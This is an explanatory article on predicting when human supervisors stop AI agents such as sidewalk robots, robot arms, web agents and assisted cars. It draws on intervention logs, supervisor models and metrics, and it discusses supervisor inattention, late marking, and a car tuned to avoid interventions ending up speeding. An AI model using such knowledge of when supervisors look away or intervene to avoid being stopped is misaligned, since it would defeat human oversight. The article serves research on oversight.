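# Predicting when a human supervisor will stop an AI agent, from records of past interventions

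## What is recorded when a supervisor stops an agent

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task by choosing one action after another. It may steer a robot, drive a car, click through a website or edit a program. Many agents have a human supervisor who watches and steps in when something goes wrong or looks likely to. Developers often record what the agent observed and did, and mark where the supervisor stepped in. This record is an *intervention log*, and a *stop predictor* is a model trained on it to estimate when the supervisor would step in next. The main reason to build a stop predictor is to save human labour. An agent that learns by trial and error may need 100 million steps of practice, and *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out that no person can watch all of them.

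Take a small wheeled robot that drives itself along a sidewalk while a person follows with a remote control. Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020), in *LaND*, collected 17.4 km of sidewalk driving this way in six hours. Whenever the robot hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to, the person switched off its autonomy, steered it back to a good position and switched the autonomy on again. Every half metre the software saved the camera image, the change of heading that the robot had commanded, and a mark for whether the autonomy was on or off. Ten lines of such a log, invented for illustration and with the images put into words, could look like this:

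| Line | Observation | Proposed action | Intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear sidewalk, hedge on the left | Straight on | 0 |
| 2 | Parked bicycle ahead | 10° left | 0 |
| 3 | Bicycle close on the right | Straight on | 0 |
| 4 | Clear sidewalk | 10° right | 0 |
| 5 | Driveway opening on the right | 5° right | 0 |
| 6 | Driveway fills half the view | 15° right | 1 |
| 7 | Clear sidewalk, after the person has steered the robot back | Straight on | 0 |
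| 8 | Sun glare, kerb on the left | 5° left | 0 |
| 9 | Kerb very close on the left | 5° left | 0 |
| 10 | Kerb very close on the left | 20° right | 0 |

The *policy* is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that the agent uses to turn observations into actions. In line 6 the policy proposed a turn into the driveway and the person cut it short. This was a *stop*, an intervention that prevents or ends the agent's own action, whether or not the supervisor then does anything in its place. Steering the robot back onto the sidewalk was the *correction*. If the supervisor substitutes a different action in the same step, the event is an *override*. In the experiments by Saunders and colleagues, for example, an overseer watched an agent play Atari video games, intercepted dangerous moves and sent the game safe ones instead. *Intervention* covers all of these, including a correction without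 a stop, such as when a user gives a coding agent a new instruction and lets it carry on.

Two more terms apply to robots and vehicles. A *disengagement* is the switch from automated to human control, whoever starts it, and a *takeover* is a disengagement that the human starts. Line 6 is both. If a car detects a fault in its own sensors and returns control to the driver, its log records a disengagement that no supervisor chose. In the text current to September 2024, the California Code of Regulations section *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined disengagement more narrowly, limiting it to detected failures and cases where safety required the switch. It also required companies testing self-driving cars to report who started each disengagement (the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger), which anyone predicting human decisions from these records needs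 to know.

### The prediction task

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, studied people who share a web browser with an agent, and their statement of the task fits the sidewalk robot just as well. At step t the agent has an observation o_t, for them a screenshot together with a structured text description of the page. It proposes an action a_t. Behind it lies a history h_t, the earlier observations and actions. The label y_t is 1 if the human intervenes at that step and 0 otherwise. The predictor estimates

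p(y_t = 1 | h_t, o_t, a_t),

the probability of an intervention given the history, the observation and the proposed action.

Without the proposed action, line 6 would be ambiguous, because a supervisor would have no reason to stop a robot that faced the same driveway but went straight on. The history matters because some reasons for intervening don't show in any single line. For example, Guo and colleagues found that users interrupted when the agent kept repeating a useless action. Saunders and colleagues left the history out and labelled each pair of game state and action as blocked or not. Kahn and colleagues estimated the probability of an intervention for each action in a future sequence.

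The formula predicts whether a supervisor will stop the agent, which can differ from whether the agent will fail and from whether anyone should stop it.

The chance that an agent will fail is different from the chance that a supervisor will stop it. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) defines the risk of taking action a in situation s as 1 − Q(s, a), where Q is the estimated chance that the robot's own policy goes on to reach the goal, with later success counting for somewhat less. This definition doesn't consider whether a human would have lost patience on the way. Supervisors commonly stop agents that haven't failed. In the Atari game Pong, Saunders and colleagues had the overseer block the paddle from entering the bottom of the screen, where it does no harm in the ordinary game. Some of the web users in the study by Guo and colleagues stepped in because the agent's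 choice went against a preference they had never stated, such as a brand of toothpaste, and some halted it as a precaution before it had done anything wrong. An agent can also fail without being stopped. The decisive error in Pong may come hundreds of frames before the player loses the point, too early for an overseer watching only the last few frames to block it.

California's regulator had the same problem. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* reports that stakeholders wanted a different measure to replace disengagement reports, because companies were liable to overreport routine deactivations unrelated to safety. The department adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. The DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement,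 Authorize Trucks and Transit*, lists system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking among the new safety metrics.

The log doesn't show whether the supervisor *should* have stopped the agent, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise and on the downsides of interrupting. In line 9, the robot came very close to the kerb and the supervisor did nothing. They may have judged correctly that it would recover, or they may have been looking at their phone. The log has a 0 in either case, and if a predictor that fits the log well is used to decide when to stop robots, it will let the next one come just as close. Saunders and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a catastrophic action as one the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances. That is reasonable when the overseer is attentive and the danger is easy to see. Otherwise, a stop predictor imitates one supervisor,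 including their lapses.

### Who decides when the supervisor steps in

The sidewalk robot is under *human-gated* supervision: the person watches all the time and chooses the moment. Under *robot-gated* supervision the system chooses, and calls the person when some estimate crosses a threshold (the name is also used for software agents). Hoque and colleagues argue that human gating breaks down once a few people must look after many robots. They measure the supervisor's burden as

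B = C × (L + I),

where C is the expected number of switches to human control in one run, L the time lost in switching over and back, and I the number of actions the human takes per intervention. With ten switches, a loss of 5 steps per switch and 20 human actions each time, the burden is 250 steps. The formula has no term for time spent watching, which is the largest cost of human gating, so it can compare one robot-gated system with another but flatters any system that needs a constant observer.

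The meaning of a 0 in the log also depends on the gating. Under human gating, a 0 means that a person was there and let the action pass, but under robot gating it may mean only that the system never called anyone.

Both arrangements descend from a problem in imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how a learner's small mistake carries it into situations the expert never visited, where it has nothing to copy and makes further mistakes. If the learner errs with probability ε in the expert's situations, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own. For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, that bound is 100 mistakes, one at every step, whereas the expected number would be one if errors did not compound. The paper's remedy, DAgger, is to run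 the learner, have the expert label the situations it reaches with the right action, add these to the data, retrain and repeat. Under the assumptions of the paper's analysis, the number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to T.

DAgger works better with a computer program as the expert than with a person. In its general form, it makes a weighted random choice at each step between executing the expert's action and the learner's. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that a human driver feels this as a lag in the controls and starts to steer differently. In their human-gated version, the driver takes over on seeing the car enter an unsafe region and has sole control until handing it back. Only these stretches are added to the training set, so it records how the driver steered after taking over, which the sidewalk log of Kahn and colleagues leaves out. The training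 set alone is not enough to fit a stop predictor, because it has no steps in which the driver watched the learner and let it continue. Kelly and colleagues also recorded, at each takeover, how much the outputs of an ensemble of networks trained for the same driving task differed, and they used the average of the last quarter of these readings as a threshold for unsafe situations.

DAgger addresses a problem known generally as *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the training log and those met in use. This affects stop predictors as much as policies. Saunders and colleagues note that the mix of situations and actions changes as the supervised agent learns, and again if someone uses the predictor with a different agent. Among other remedies, they propose bringing the human back for more rounds of labelling, which uses up some of the labour the predictor was meant to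 save.

### Counting right and wrong predictions

Stops are rare, which makes the obvious measure of success misleading. The share of steps at which the supervisor steps in is the *base rate*. Kahn and colleagues recorded 1,926 disengagements in 34,800 lines, a base rate of 5.5%. This figure depends partly on how much distance each line covers. If there were a line for every metre instead of every half metre, the same walk would have a base rate of about 11%.

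Suppose a log has 1,000 steps and 80 stops. A predictor that never predicts a stop is useless, but it is right at 920 steps, so its accuracy is 92%. A second predictor flags 100 steps, of which 50 are real stops and 50 are false alarms. It fails to flag the other 30 stops, which are its *missed stops*. It is right at 50 + 870 = 920 steps, so its accuracy is also 92%, and this measure does not distinguish it from the first predictor.

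*Precision* is the share of predicted stops that actually happened, here 50 of 100. *Recall* is the share of actual stops that the predictor caught, here 50 of 80. *F1* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both precision and recall are high.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts a stop | 92% | undefined | 0% | 0 |
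| Flags 100 steps, 50 correctly | 92% | 50% | 62.5% | 0.56 |
| Always predicts a stop | 8% | 8% | 100% | 0.15 |

On the web-agent test data of Guo and colleagues, a rule that never predicts an intervention has an accuracy of 85.3% but an F1 of 0. Flagging every step, as in the bottom row of the table, gives an F1 above zero. That score rises with the base rate (it is 0.257 on the same web data), so an F1 means little unless one knows how common stops were. Step-by-step counting also penalises small differences in timing. A flag half a metre before the person presses the button counts as one false alarm and one missed stop, although it may be more useful as a warning than a flag at the exact step.

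F1 treats missed stops and false alarms as equally bad, but in most uses one is worse than the other. A predictor outputs a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more stops but raises more false alarms. Saunders and colleagues wanted no missed stops, so they accepted false alarms. They suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent has enough freedom to learn its task.

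The right threshold depends on what happens when the predictor flags an action. Saunders and colleagues use their predictor as a blocker, which prevents the flagged move without asking anyone, so a missed stop lets the harm through and a false alarm stops a legitimate move. The browser agent of Guo and colleagues prompts the user only when an intervention looks likely, so a false alarm takes up the user's attention. The prediction can also help train the agent, as a penalty on actions that would probably have led a supervisor to step in.

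## Models of why and when a supervisor steps in

Several research groups have written the supervisor's decision to step in as a formula. A network trained on an intervention log only has to find patterns that came before past stops, whereas a formula requires explicit assumptions about why people step in, which others can check against what people do. A formula can also stand in for the supervisor in experiments that would take too long with a real person. The groups disagree mainly about whether the supervisor reacts to the agent's current action, the action they expect from it, or how the task has been going over the last several steps.

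### A margin between two actions

The simplest assumption is that supervisors step in when the agent's action is clearly worse than their own would be. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, used this rule to simulate supervisors for robots that learn from interventions:

P(intervene | s) = β if Q_ref(s, a_sup) > Q_ref(s, a_agent) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise.

Here s is the situation, a_sup is the action the supervisor would take, and a_agent is the action the agent takes. Q_ref(s, a) estimates how well the task will go if the agent takes action a now and a reference policy acts from then on. The supervisor tolerates an action that is worse than their own by up to a margin δ. Luo and colleagues set β close to 1. At 0.95, for example, the simulated supervisor overlooks one bad action in twenty and interrupts one acceptable action in twenty.

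When the sidewalk robot approaches a driveway, Q_ref might be 0.9 for going straight, as the supervisor would, and 0.7 for turning right, as the robot does. The gap is 0.2, so a supervisor with δ = 0.1 has a 95% chance of stepping in, and one with δ = 0.3 has a 5% chance.

This model separates the supervisor's judgement from their skill. Someone may see that a robot arm is doing badly without being able to steer it well, so Luo and colleagues used one policy for judging and another, sometimes much worse, for acting. The formula captures this only in part, because it still compares the agent's action with the supervisor's own. If both actions would do equally badly, the formula predicts no intervention, even when the supervisor clearly sees the problem.

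With the 5% rate of needless interruptions, an agent that never did anything wrong would still be interrupted about 50 times in 1,000 steps. That is close to the 5.5% base rate for the sidewalk robot of Kahn and colleagues, which did drive into things. Luo and colleagues concede that the model may not fully represent real people. They also had a person supervise a real robot arm, which learned to insert a peg and unfold a cloth. This is good evidence for their learning method, but the person could have used a quite different rule from the model's to decide when to step in.

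### What the supervisor expects the robot to do

The threshold rule presupposes that the supervisor knows the agent's action in time to compare it with their own. This was true of the overseer in the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues, who could intercept each move. A person watching a robot arm usually has to decide before the movement happens. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, therefore built their model around what the supervisor expects:

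P(intervene | s) = Σ_a π_h(a | s) · Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c).

Q(s, a) is the value of the action the supervisor has in mind. E[Q(s, a′)] is the average value of the actions they expect from the robot, given their mental model of it. The constant c is the effort of stepping in. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability, as in a probit model. A result of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84%, and −1 gives 16%. The sum runs over all the actions the supervisor might have in mind, weighted by the probability π_h(a | s) that they would choose each one. The model treats the supervisor as a noisy expert, for whom this probability is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)).

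Suppose that at the driveway, going straight on has a value of 2 and turning right has a value of 0. The supervisor would then choose to go straight on with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88. If they think there is an 80% chance that the robot will turn right, the expected value of its action is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.4.

| Effort c | If they would go straight on | If they would turn right | Overall probability of stepping in |
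|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Φ(1.1) = 0.86 | Φ(−0.9) = 0.18 | 0.88 × 0.86 + 0.12 × 0.18 = 0.78 |
| 2 | Φ(−0.4) = 0.34 | Φ(−2.4) = 0.01 | 0.88 × 0.34 + 0.12 × 0.01 = 0.30 |

With the controls in hand (c = 0.5), the supervisor steps in 78% of the time. If they had to get up and fetch the controls first (c = 2), they would step in less than a third of the time, although the danger is the same. Their beliefs matter just as much. If they have the controls in hand but are sure that the robot will go straight on, the probability drops to 27%, even if the robot is about to turn. The formula doesn't include the robot's actual action, unlike the prediction task as Guo and colleagues state it.

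To fit the model to a log, Korkmaz and Bıyık use a consequence of the noisy-expert assumption:

ln π_h(a | s) − ln π_h(a′ | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

Differences in log-probability can therefore replace differences in value, so no one has to specify a reward for the task. Two neural networks, one for the supervisor's policy and one for their mental model, are trained on the whole log. This includes the steps without an intervention, which are evidence that the supervisor expected the robot to do well enough.

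The effort c is much less meaningful in practice than in the example. Korkmaz and Bıyık set it by hand for each task, together with a noise scale σ that divides the difference inside Φ, because log-probabilities vary widely in size between tasks. They use c = 3 and σ = 1 for a simulated moon landing, and c = 150 and σ = 200 for a simulated arm pressing a button. With these settings, a supervisor whose own action would be no better than the one they expect from the robot would step in 0.1% of the time in the moon landing and 23% of the time in the button task. So c partly compensates for the scale of the log-probabilities, and one can't read it as a measure of how much effort an intervention took.

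Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model on ten people who supervised a real robot arm as it tried to put an octagonal block through the matching hole. People intervened at a rate of roughly 30–40%. MILE predicted their interventions better than a rule that never predicts one, and better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds. The study didn't vary how hard it was to take over or what people believed about the robot, so it can't show that expectation and effort cause interventions. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, similarly object that no one has evaluated whether MILE reflects how people decide. They also cite their own earlier experiment, in which people stepped in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot appeared more competent. Under MILE's formula, people should be less likely to step in when they think better of the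 robot.

Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people's mental models may be wrong, and that people may wait to see whether a robot recovers before they take control. A formula that uses only the current situation cannot represent this waiting.

### A lack of progress

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (*Q-OIL*, 2026) recorded what people respond to before writing down a model. Eight people experienced in remote-controlling robots each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks, and could take over with a 3D mouse. This gave 24 runs and about 200,000 steps. For each task, the researchers also trained a reference policy that could do it well, and used it to obtain V(s), an estimate of how close situation s is to success, and Q(s, a), the same estimate if the arm takes action a in that situation.

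The results contradict the threshold rule. Relative to the best available action, the robot's action was worth about the same at the steps where people stepped in as at the steps where they didn't. The difference lay in what had happened just before. Value had typically levelled off or dropped ahead of a takeover, and progress was lower before takeovers than elsewhere for all eight participants. The model that Teegavarapu and colleagues drew from this is

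P(intervene) = α if V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise,

where α is meant to be the higher probability and k is the number of steps over which the supervisor judges progress. They searched for the k and δ that gave the best F1, with one pair of values for all participants and tasks, and arrived at k = 9 and δ = −0.158.

Because δ is negative, value has to fall to meet the condition, and the drop has to be large. In these tasks V is roughly 0.99^d, where d is the number of steps left to the goal under the reference policy. A drop from 0.80 to 0.64, which corresponds to going from 22 steps away to 44, just meets the condition. An arm that stays motionless for nine steps doesn't meet it. Teegavarapu and colleagues say that people step in when progress stalls, but the fitted rule detects setbacks. It also can't detect setbacks early in a long task, because V is already below 0.158 when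 the goal is more than about 184 steps away and can't fall that far.

On held-out data, the progress model had a precision of 0.175 and a recall of 0.606. A rule based on how suboptimal the current action is had a precision of 0.114 and a recall of 0.449. Flagging steps at random, at the rate of real interventions, scored 0.084 on both. The table applies these figures to a log of 1,000 steps with 84 stops, and adds a rule that flags every step.

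| Rule | Steps flagged | Stops caught | Stops missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of progress | 291 | 51 | 33 | 240 | 0.27 |
| Suboptimal action | 332 | 38 | 46 | 294 | 0.18 |
| Random | 84 | 7 | 77 | 77 | 0.08 |
| Flag every step | 1,000 | 84 | 0 | 916 | 0.15 |

The progress model is clearly the best of these, with twice the precision of random flags. It would still predict stops poorly, because it flags about 290 steps to catch 51 stops and misses another 33. The suboptimal-action rule hardly improves on flagging every step, which casts doubt on simulations that rely on it.

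The study's design may explain some of the progress model's lead. Teegavarapu and colleagues describe participants as intervening when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. If participants were instructed to do this, the instructions partly produced the result. The researchers also tuned k and δ on held-out data. If the scores come from the same data, they are slightly too high, though fitting two numbers to so many steps leaves little room for overfitting. The 8.4% base rate is also unclear. People were in control for about 40,000 of the 200,000 steps, or 20%, so the 8.4% must come from a different count, perhaps of the moments when takeovers began.

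The model is also hard to use in practice because it needs V, which came from a policy that could already do the task. Someone training a robot on a new task has no such policy, and might not need the supervisor if they had one.

The same recordings cast doubt on an assumption shared by the threshold rule and MILE, that people step in because they have a better action than the robot's. Depending on the participant, the human's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections. By the same estimates, the actions people took after stepping in took 3.16 times as many steps to reach the goal as the best action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. These estimates may understate how good people's actions were, because a task often has several good solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right, and a reference policy that has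 learned one of them may undervalue the other.

Wang and colleagues use a neural network to learn which aspects of the robot's motion predict an intervention. At each time step, the network receives seven measures of that motion, including the distance to the goal, the deviation from a smooth path and how easily an onlooker could tell where the robot is heading. It outputs F(t), the probability that the person has stepped in by time t, so F(t) − F(t−1) is the probability that they step in at exactly time t. If F rises from 0.20 to 0.35 in one step, for example, that probability is 15%. Like the progress model, the network takes the past into account and requires the goal to be known.

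### Simulated supervisors

Comparing six ways of training a robot, on several tasks and with several repetitions, could take millions of supervised steps, and people would tire or change their habits. Researchers therefore use these formulas as *simulated supervisors*. The formula determines when to step in, and a trained policy then controls the robot. Teegavarapu and colleagues used a half-trained policy that succeeded 50–70% of the time, and sampled the length of each takeover from the shortest three quarters of the human takeovers they had recorded.

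The choice of formula for when supervisors step in can change how well the agent learns by a lot. Luo and colleagues used the same learning method to train a simulated hand to turn a pen under two kinds of supervision. The hand averaged 78 when supervisors followed the threshold rule and 35 when they stepped in at random moments, on a scale where a strong expert scores 100.

Korkmaz and Bıyık's simulations also risk circularity, because the simulated supervisor stepped in according to MILE's formula and the robot used the same formula to interpret the interventions. The robot therefore started with the right kind of model of its supervisor, which it wouldn't have with a real person. For this reason, their experiments with people are more informative than the simulations, even though they were small.

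Teegavarapu and colleagues checked whether simulated supervisors lead to the same conclusions as real ones. Four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, lifting an object and moving a can, in 48 runs. The researchers ranked the methods by final success rate, then repeated the exercise with three simulated supervisors. The ranking from the progress model matched the ranking from human supervision exactly (Spearman rank correlation of 1.0). The rankings from the suboptimal-action and random supervisors matched it less well. Results with the suboptimal-action supervisor favoured HG-DAgger, the human-gated method of Kelly and colleagues, so someone relying on them could have picked the wrong method. The comparison did not include MILE's formula.

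The perfect correlation is less impressive than it sounds because it covers only six methods. If two neighbours in the ranking had changed places, it would have been 0.94. Two of the six methods were versions of Q-OIL, the learning method that the paper proposes. Two others failed to learn within the allotted steps under human supervision, so their order at the bottom may be due to chance. Both tasks also belong to the family on which the researchers had fitted k and δ. The simulated supervisor could rank the methods perfectly without stepping in at the right moments, and its precision of 0.175 indicates that most of its interventions come at the wrong ones. It may still be good enough for choosing between learning methods, which only requires that its errors not favour one method over another.

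Each simulated supervisor in that comparison applies one rule to everyone, but people differ in when they step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. Everyone saw the same pre-recorded runs until they stepped in, so any difference in timing had to come from the people. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced operators. They reacted to obvious signs of trouble, such as a robot stuck near a wall, while those who knew more about robots gave it time to recover.

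Novices may have a smaller margin δ, a lower effort c or less faith in the robot, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Only five participants counted as experienced. The analysis appears to treat the 108 interventions as independent, although each person contributed four, so the result is less certain than its p-value of 0.006 suggests. The tunnel accounted for more of the variation than expertise did.

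*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) uses data from a study of 27 novice and expert operators to simulate novices and experts separately. For each simulated operator, it draws a habitual distance from those recorded for their group. The operator keeps this habit for a whole run when choosing how far from the robot to place the point it should drive to. This part of the simulation models where people send the robot, but not when they decide to send it there.

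### Why drivers take over

In the robot experiments, value meant success at the task, but drivers often take over from a car that would have reached its destination. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), a study of Tesla users, lists the reasons earlier research found. Some are hazards the driver sees coming, such as roadworks, bad weather or an emergency vehicle. Others are a planned lane change, someone else's reckless driving, distrust and discomfort. A high workload may also lead drivers to switch off automation that is working reliably.

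*An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) measured how common such reasons are. Seventeen people commuted for a week in a Porsche that controlled its own speed while they steered. After each intervention, they recorded a voice note saying what they had done and why. They intervened 3,335 times in 92.8 hours, or once every 1.7 minutes. The shares below weight every driver equally.

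| Reason | Share of interventions | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 53.7% | Wanting to go faster on a straight road |
| Limits of the system | 27.7% | Braking to give way or for a red light |
| Wrong input data | 12.3% | The car misses a vehicle ahead or misreads a speed limit |
| Other, unintended or unknown | 6.0% | Touching a control by accident |

Over half of the interventions were unrelated to any failure or limitation of the system. The most common kind was a change of speed on a straight road, usually made by raising the set speed slightly above the legal limit. This is a correction rather than a takeover, because the automation stays on. A stop predictor trained on these data would correctly predict that drivers intervene when the car keeps to the speed limit. If an engineer then adjusted the car to avoid interventions, it would drive above the limit.

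Preferences also varied widely between drivers. Six of the 17 accounted for over 80% of the cases in which a driver slowed down for a lower speed limit later than the car would have. Two never set the speed above the limit. The threshold rule and MILE could in principle handle this variation with a separate value function for each driver, but the progress model, as fitted, could not because it uses one measure of progress for everyone.

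Drivers who intervened more often per minute were less satisfied with the system (rank correlation −0.60). The correlation was weaker (−0.32) and not statistically significant for interventions in situations the system wasn't designed to handle. Schwager and colleagues suggest that drivers forgive a system for failing in such situations, but with 17 participants, the difference between the correlations could be due to chance. All the participants worked for Porsche, already knew the system and had been told to intervene whenever they wanted, which probably increased the share of interventions made out of preference.

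Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, had far more data but no voice notes. They collected 16,446 disengagements from 364 drivers, then used video and vehicle signals to remove unclear cases and those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a junction. This left 6,206 disengagements, or 38%. Many takeovers in a raw driving log may therefore reflect where the driver wanted to go rather than how well the car was driving. Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 safety-critical cases. In 43% of them the car was rapidly closing in on a vehicle ahead, and in 11% another car had suddenly cut in. These percentages don't apply to takeovers in general, because they selected the cases for signs of danger.

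Wang and Zhou also tested an idea similar to the threshold rule, using ordinary human braking as the reference. They fitted a braking formula to 822 cases in which a driver took over and kept following the same vehicle. For each moment before a takeover, they calculated how the car would have approached the vehicle ahead if it had braked like these drivers from one second earlier. They compared this with the car's actual approach using *looming*, the closing speed divided by the gap. A car closing at 5 m/s on a vehicle 50 m ahead has a looming of 0.1 per second.

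In 1,887 episodes of closing in, 308 of which ended in a disengagement, drivers were more likely to take over when looming exceeded the human reference. Each extra 0.01 per second raised the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second by about 20%. However, the human reference improved the model's predictions only slightly, because nearly all of its predictive power came from how urgent the situation was. Wang and Zhou measured how often their model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen interval with a disengagement than to one without, where guessing would give 0.5. The result was 0.756 with speed, looming and similar measures alone, and 0.765 with the human reference added.

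## What intervention records miss and distort

A stop predictor can fit its training log closely and still be bad at finding unacceptable actions, because intervention logs contain errors. Supervisors look away, react late or step in out of caution, and the people who record these events add further distortions.

Even a fairly good supervisor produces a flawed intervention log. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, 50 of them unacceptable. The supervisor watches 70% of the time, regardless of what the agent is doing. While watching, they stop 90% of the unacceptable steps and 2% of the acceptable ones.

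| Steps | Number | Watched | Stopped | Marked 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 50 | 35 | 31.5 | 18.5 |
| Acceptable | 950 | 665 | 13.3 | 936.7 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 44.8 | 955.2 |

The log contains about 45 stops, 30% of which were unneeded. It also contains 18 or 19 unacceptable steps that look as if the supervisor had accepted them. Fifteen of these steps happened while the supervisor wasn't watching.

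These errors also affect a predictor's measured performance. Measured against this log, an ideal predictor that flags exactly the 50 unacceptable steps has a precision of 63%, a recall of 70% and an F1 of 0.66. To score higher, a predictor would have to learn when the supervisor isn't watching, or which harmless steps make them nervous. A predictor that matched the log perfectly would have an F1 of 1 but would miss 18 or 19 unacceptable steps.

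### Silence that is not approval

Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, had people watch a pointer move around a dial in even steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. If supervisors of AI agents tire in the same way, the lack of an intervention late in a shift is weaker evidence of approval than the lack of one at the start.

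Too much trust has a similar effect. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'*, had people monitor an automated system while doing other tasks by hand. The participants caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability had been constant than when it had varied. People whose only task was monitoring didn't have this problem. A supervisor who also answers email, or looks after several robots, is therefore more likely to leave false 0s, especially if the agent usually does well.

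How much this harms a predictor depends on when the supervisor looks away. In the example, the supervisor looks away at random, so an unacceptable step has a 63% chance of being stopped and an acceptable one a 1.4% chance. A predictor that learned these probabilities would still rank every unacceptable step above every acceptable one, but the probabilities would be too low, which affects the choice of threshold. If the supervisor watched only half the time, unacceptable steps would have a 45% chance of being stopped, and a predictor with a 50% threshold would flag nothing.

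The ranking goes wrong if attention depends on the situation. Suppose a driver watches a quiet, straight road only 10% of the time, so an unacceptable action there has a 9% chance of being stopped. Near roadworks, the same driver watches constantly and, out of nervousness, stops 10% of acceptable actions. A predictor trained on this driver's records, however many there are, will rate an acceptable action near roadworks as slightly more likely to need a stop than an unacceptable one on the quiet road.

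One remedy is to record where the supervisor is looking and leave unwatched steps out of the training set. In the example, this would reduce the number of unacceptable steps marked 0 from 18 or 19 to 3 or 4. This remedy doesn't help when a supervisor looks at the screen but trusts the agent too much to check. In that case, developers can insert known failures and count how many the supervisor stops. Inserting failures is practical in a simulator but rarely on a public road, and supervisors who expect them may watch more closely than usual.

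### When the mark is in the wrong place

Supervisors often stop an agent later than the mistake that caused the stop. In the robot arm study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, for example, supervisors reacted to a recent lack of progress. A predictor that uses only the step where the stop was recorded may learn to associate stops with harmless actions. It can also learn to recognize trouble only once it is obvious, too late for a useful warning. Precautionary stops are recorded too early, before the agent has made any mistake, and some supervisors make more of them than others.

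What gets marked as an intervention also depends on how researchers build the log. Wang and Zhou reconstructed the takeovers in their ADAS-TO dataset from data recorded in cars, and no driver pressed a button to report one. The cars ran software based on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. In some cars this software did the driving, and in others it only recorded while the manufacturer's own system drove. About two thirds of the takeovers were from the manufacturers' systems.

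To reconstruct takeovers, the researchers looked for moments when the assistance changed from engaged to disengaged. They counted a change only if the assistance had been on for a minimum time beforehand and stayed off for a minimum time afterward. They ignored interruptions of less than a second so that they would not mistake a flicker in the signal for a takeover. They saved a 20-second clip centered on each remaining change, with video from the front camera and up to 100 readings per second of the car's speed, pedals, steering and distance to the vehicle ahead.

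This method finds the moment the system switched off, which can differ from the moment the driver acted. A driver may press the brake slightly before the assistance disengages. Pressing the accelerator may override the assistance without switching it off, and using a cancel button involves no pedal or steering input. Wang and Zhou therefore searched separately for the first braking or steering input. They counted steering only if the driver was turning the wheel faster than 2° per second. In 65.6% of the takeovers with such an input, the first one came before the logged disengagement.

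The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, which makes little difference to many analyses. For example, the link Wang and Zhou found between looming and takeovers hardly changed when they moved the event to the first pedal input. But if the readings just before the mark include a pressed brake pedal, even a short lead can let a predictor score well by detecting that the driver has already started braking, which is useless as a warning. Wang and Zhou left driver inputs out of their model's predictors, but braking also slows the car, so its speed may contain some of the same information.

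The clips don't always show whether the driver or the system ended the automated driving. In 12 of the 308 disengagements in the main analysis, no driver input was recorded between ten seconds before the disengagement and two seconds after it. In another 54, the only recorded input came more than two seconds before the disengagement. Some of these drivers may have pressed a cancel button, and in other cases the system may have switched itself off.

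The reason for a takeover is even harder to recover. Reviewers had to judge from the video and vehicle signals which drivers were about to turn, change lanes or stop at a junction. The team labelled 325 clips a second time without seeing the first labels. Even with the full video, the two sets of labels agreed on the kind of event in only 79.4% of clips (a Cohen's kappa of 0.53, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

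One remedy for late stops is to label a stretch of time instead of a single step. Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) did this in *Arguing Machines* with 6,500 disengagements of Tesla's Autopilot. They trained a neural network to steer, and used the difference between its steering and Autopilot's over one second to predict a disengagement. Every moment from five seconds before a disengagement to one second after counted as positive. This captures early signs of trouble, but it also labels seconds in which nothing was wrong yet. The second after the disengagement is a bigger problem, because the driver may already be steering. If the data for that second contain the driver's steering in place of Autopilot's, the network's steering is being compared with the driver's, and a takeover that has already happened can count as a correct prediction.

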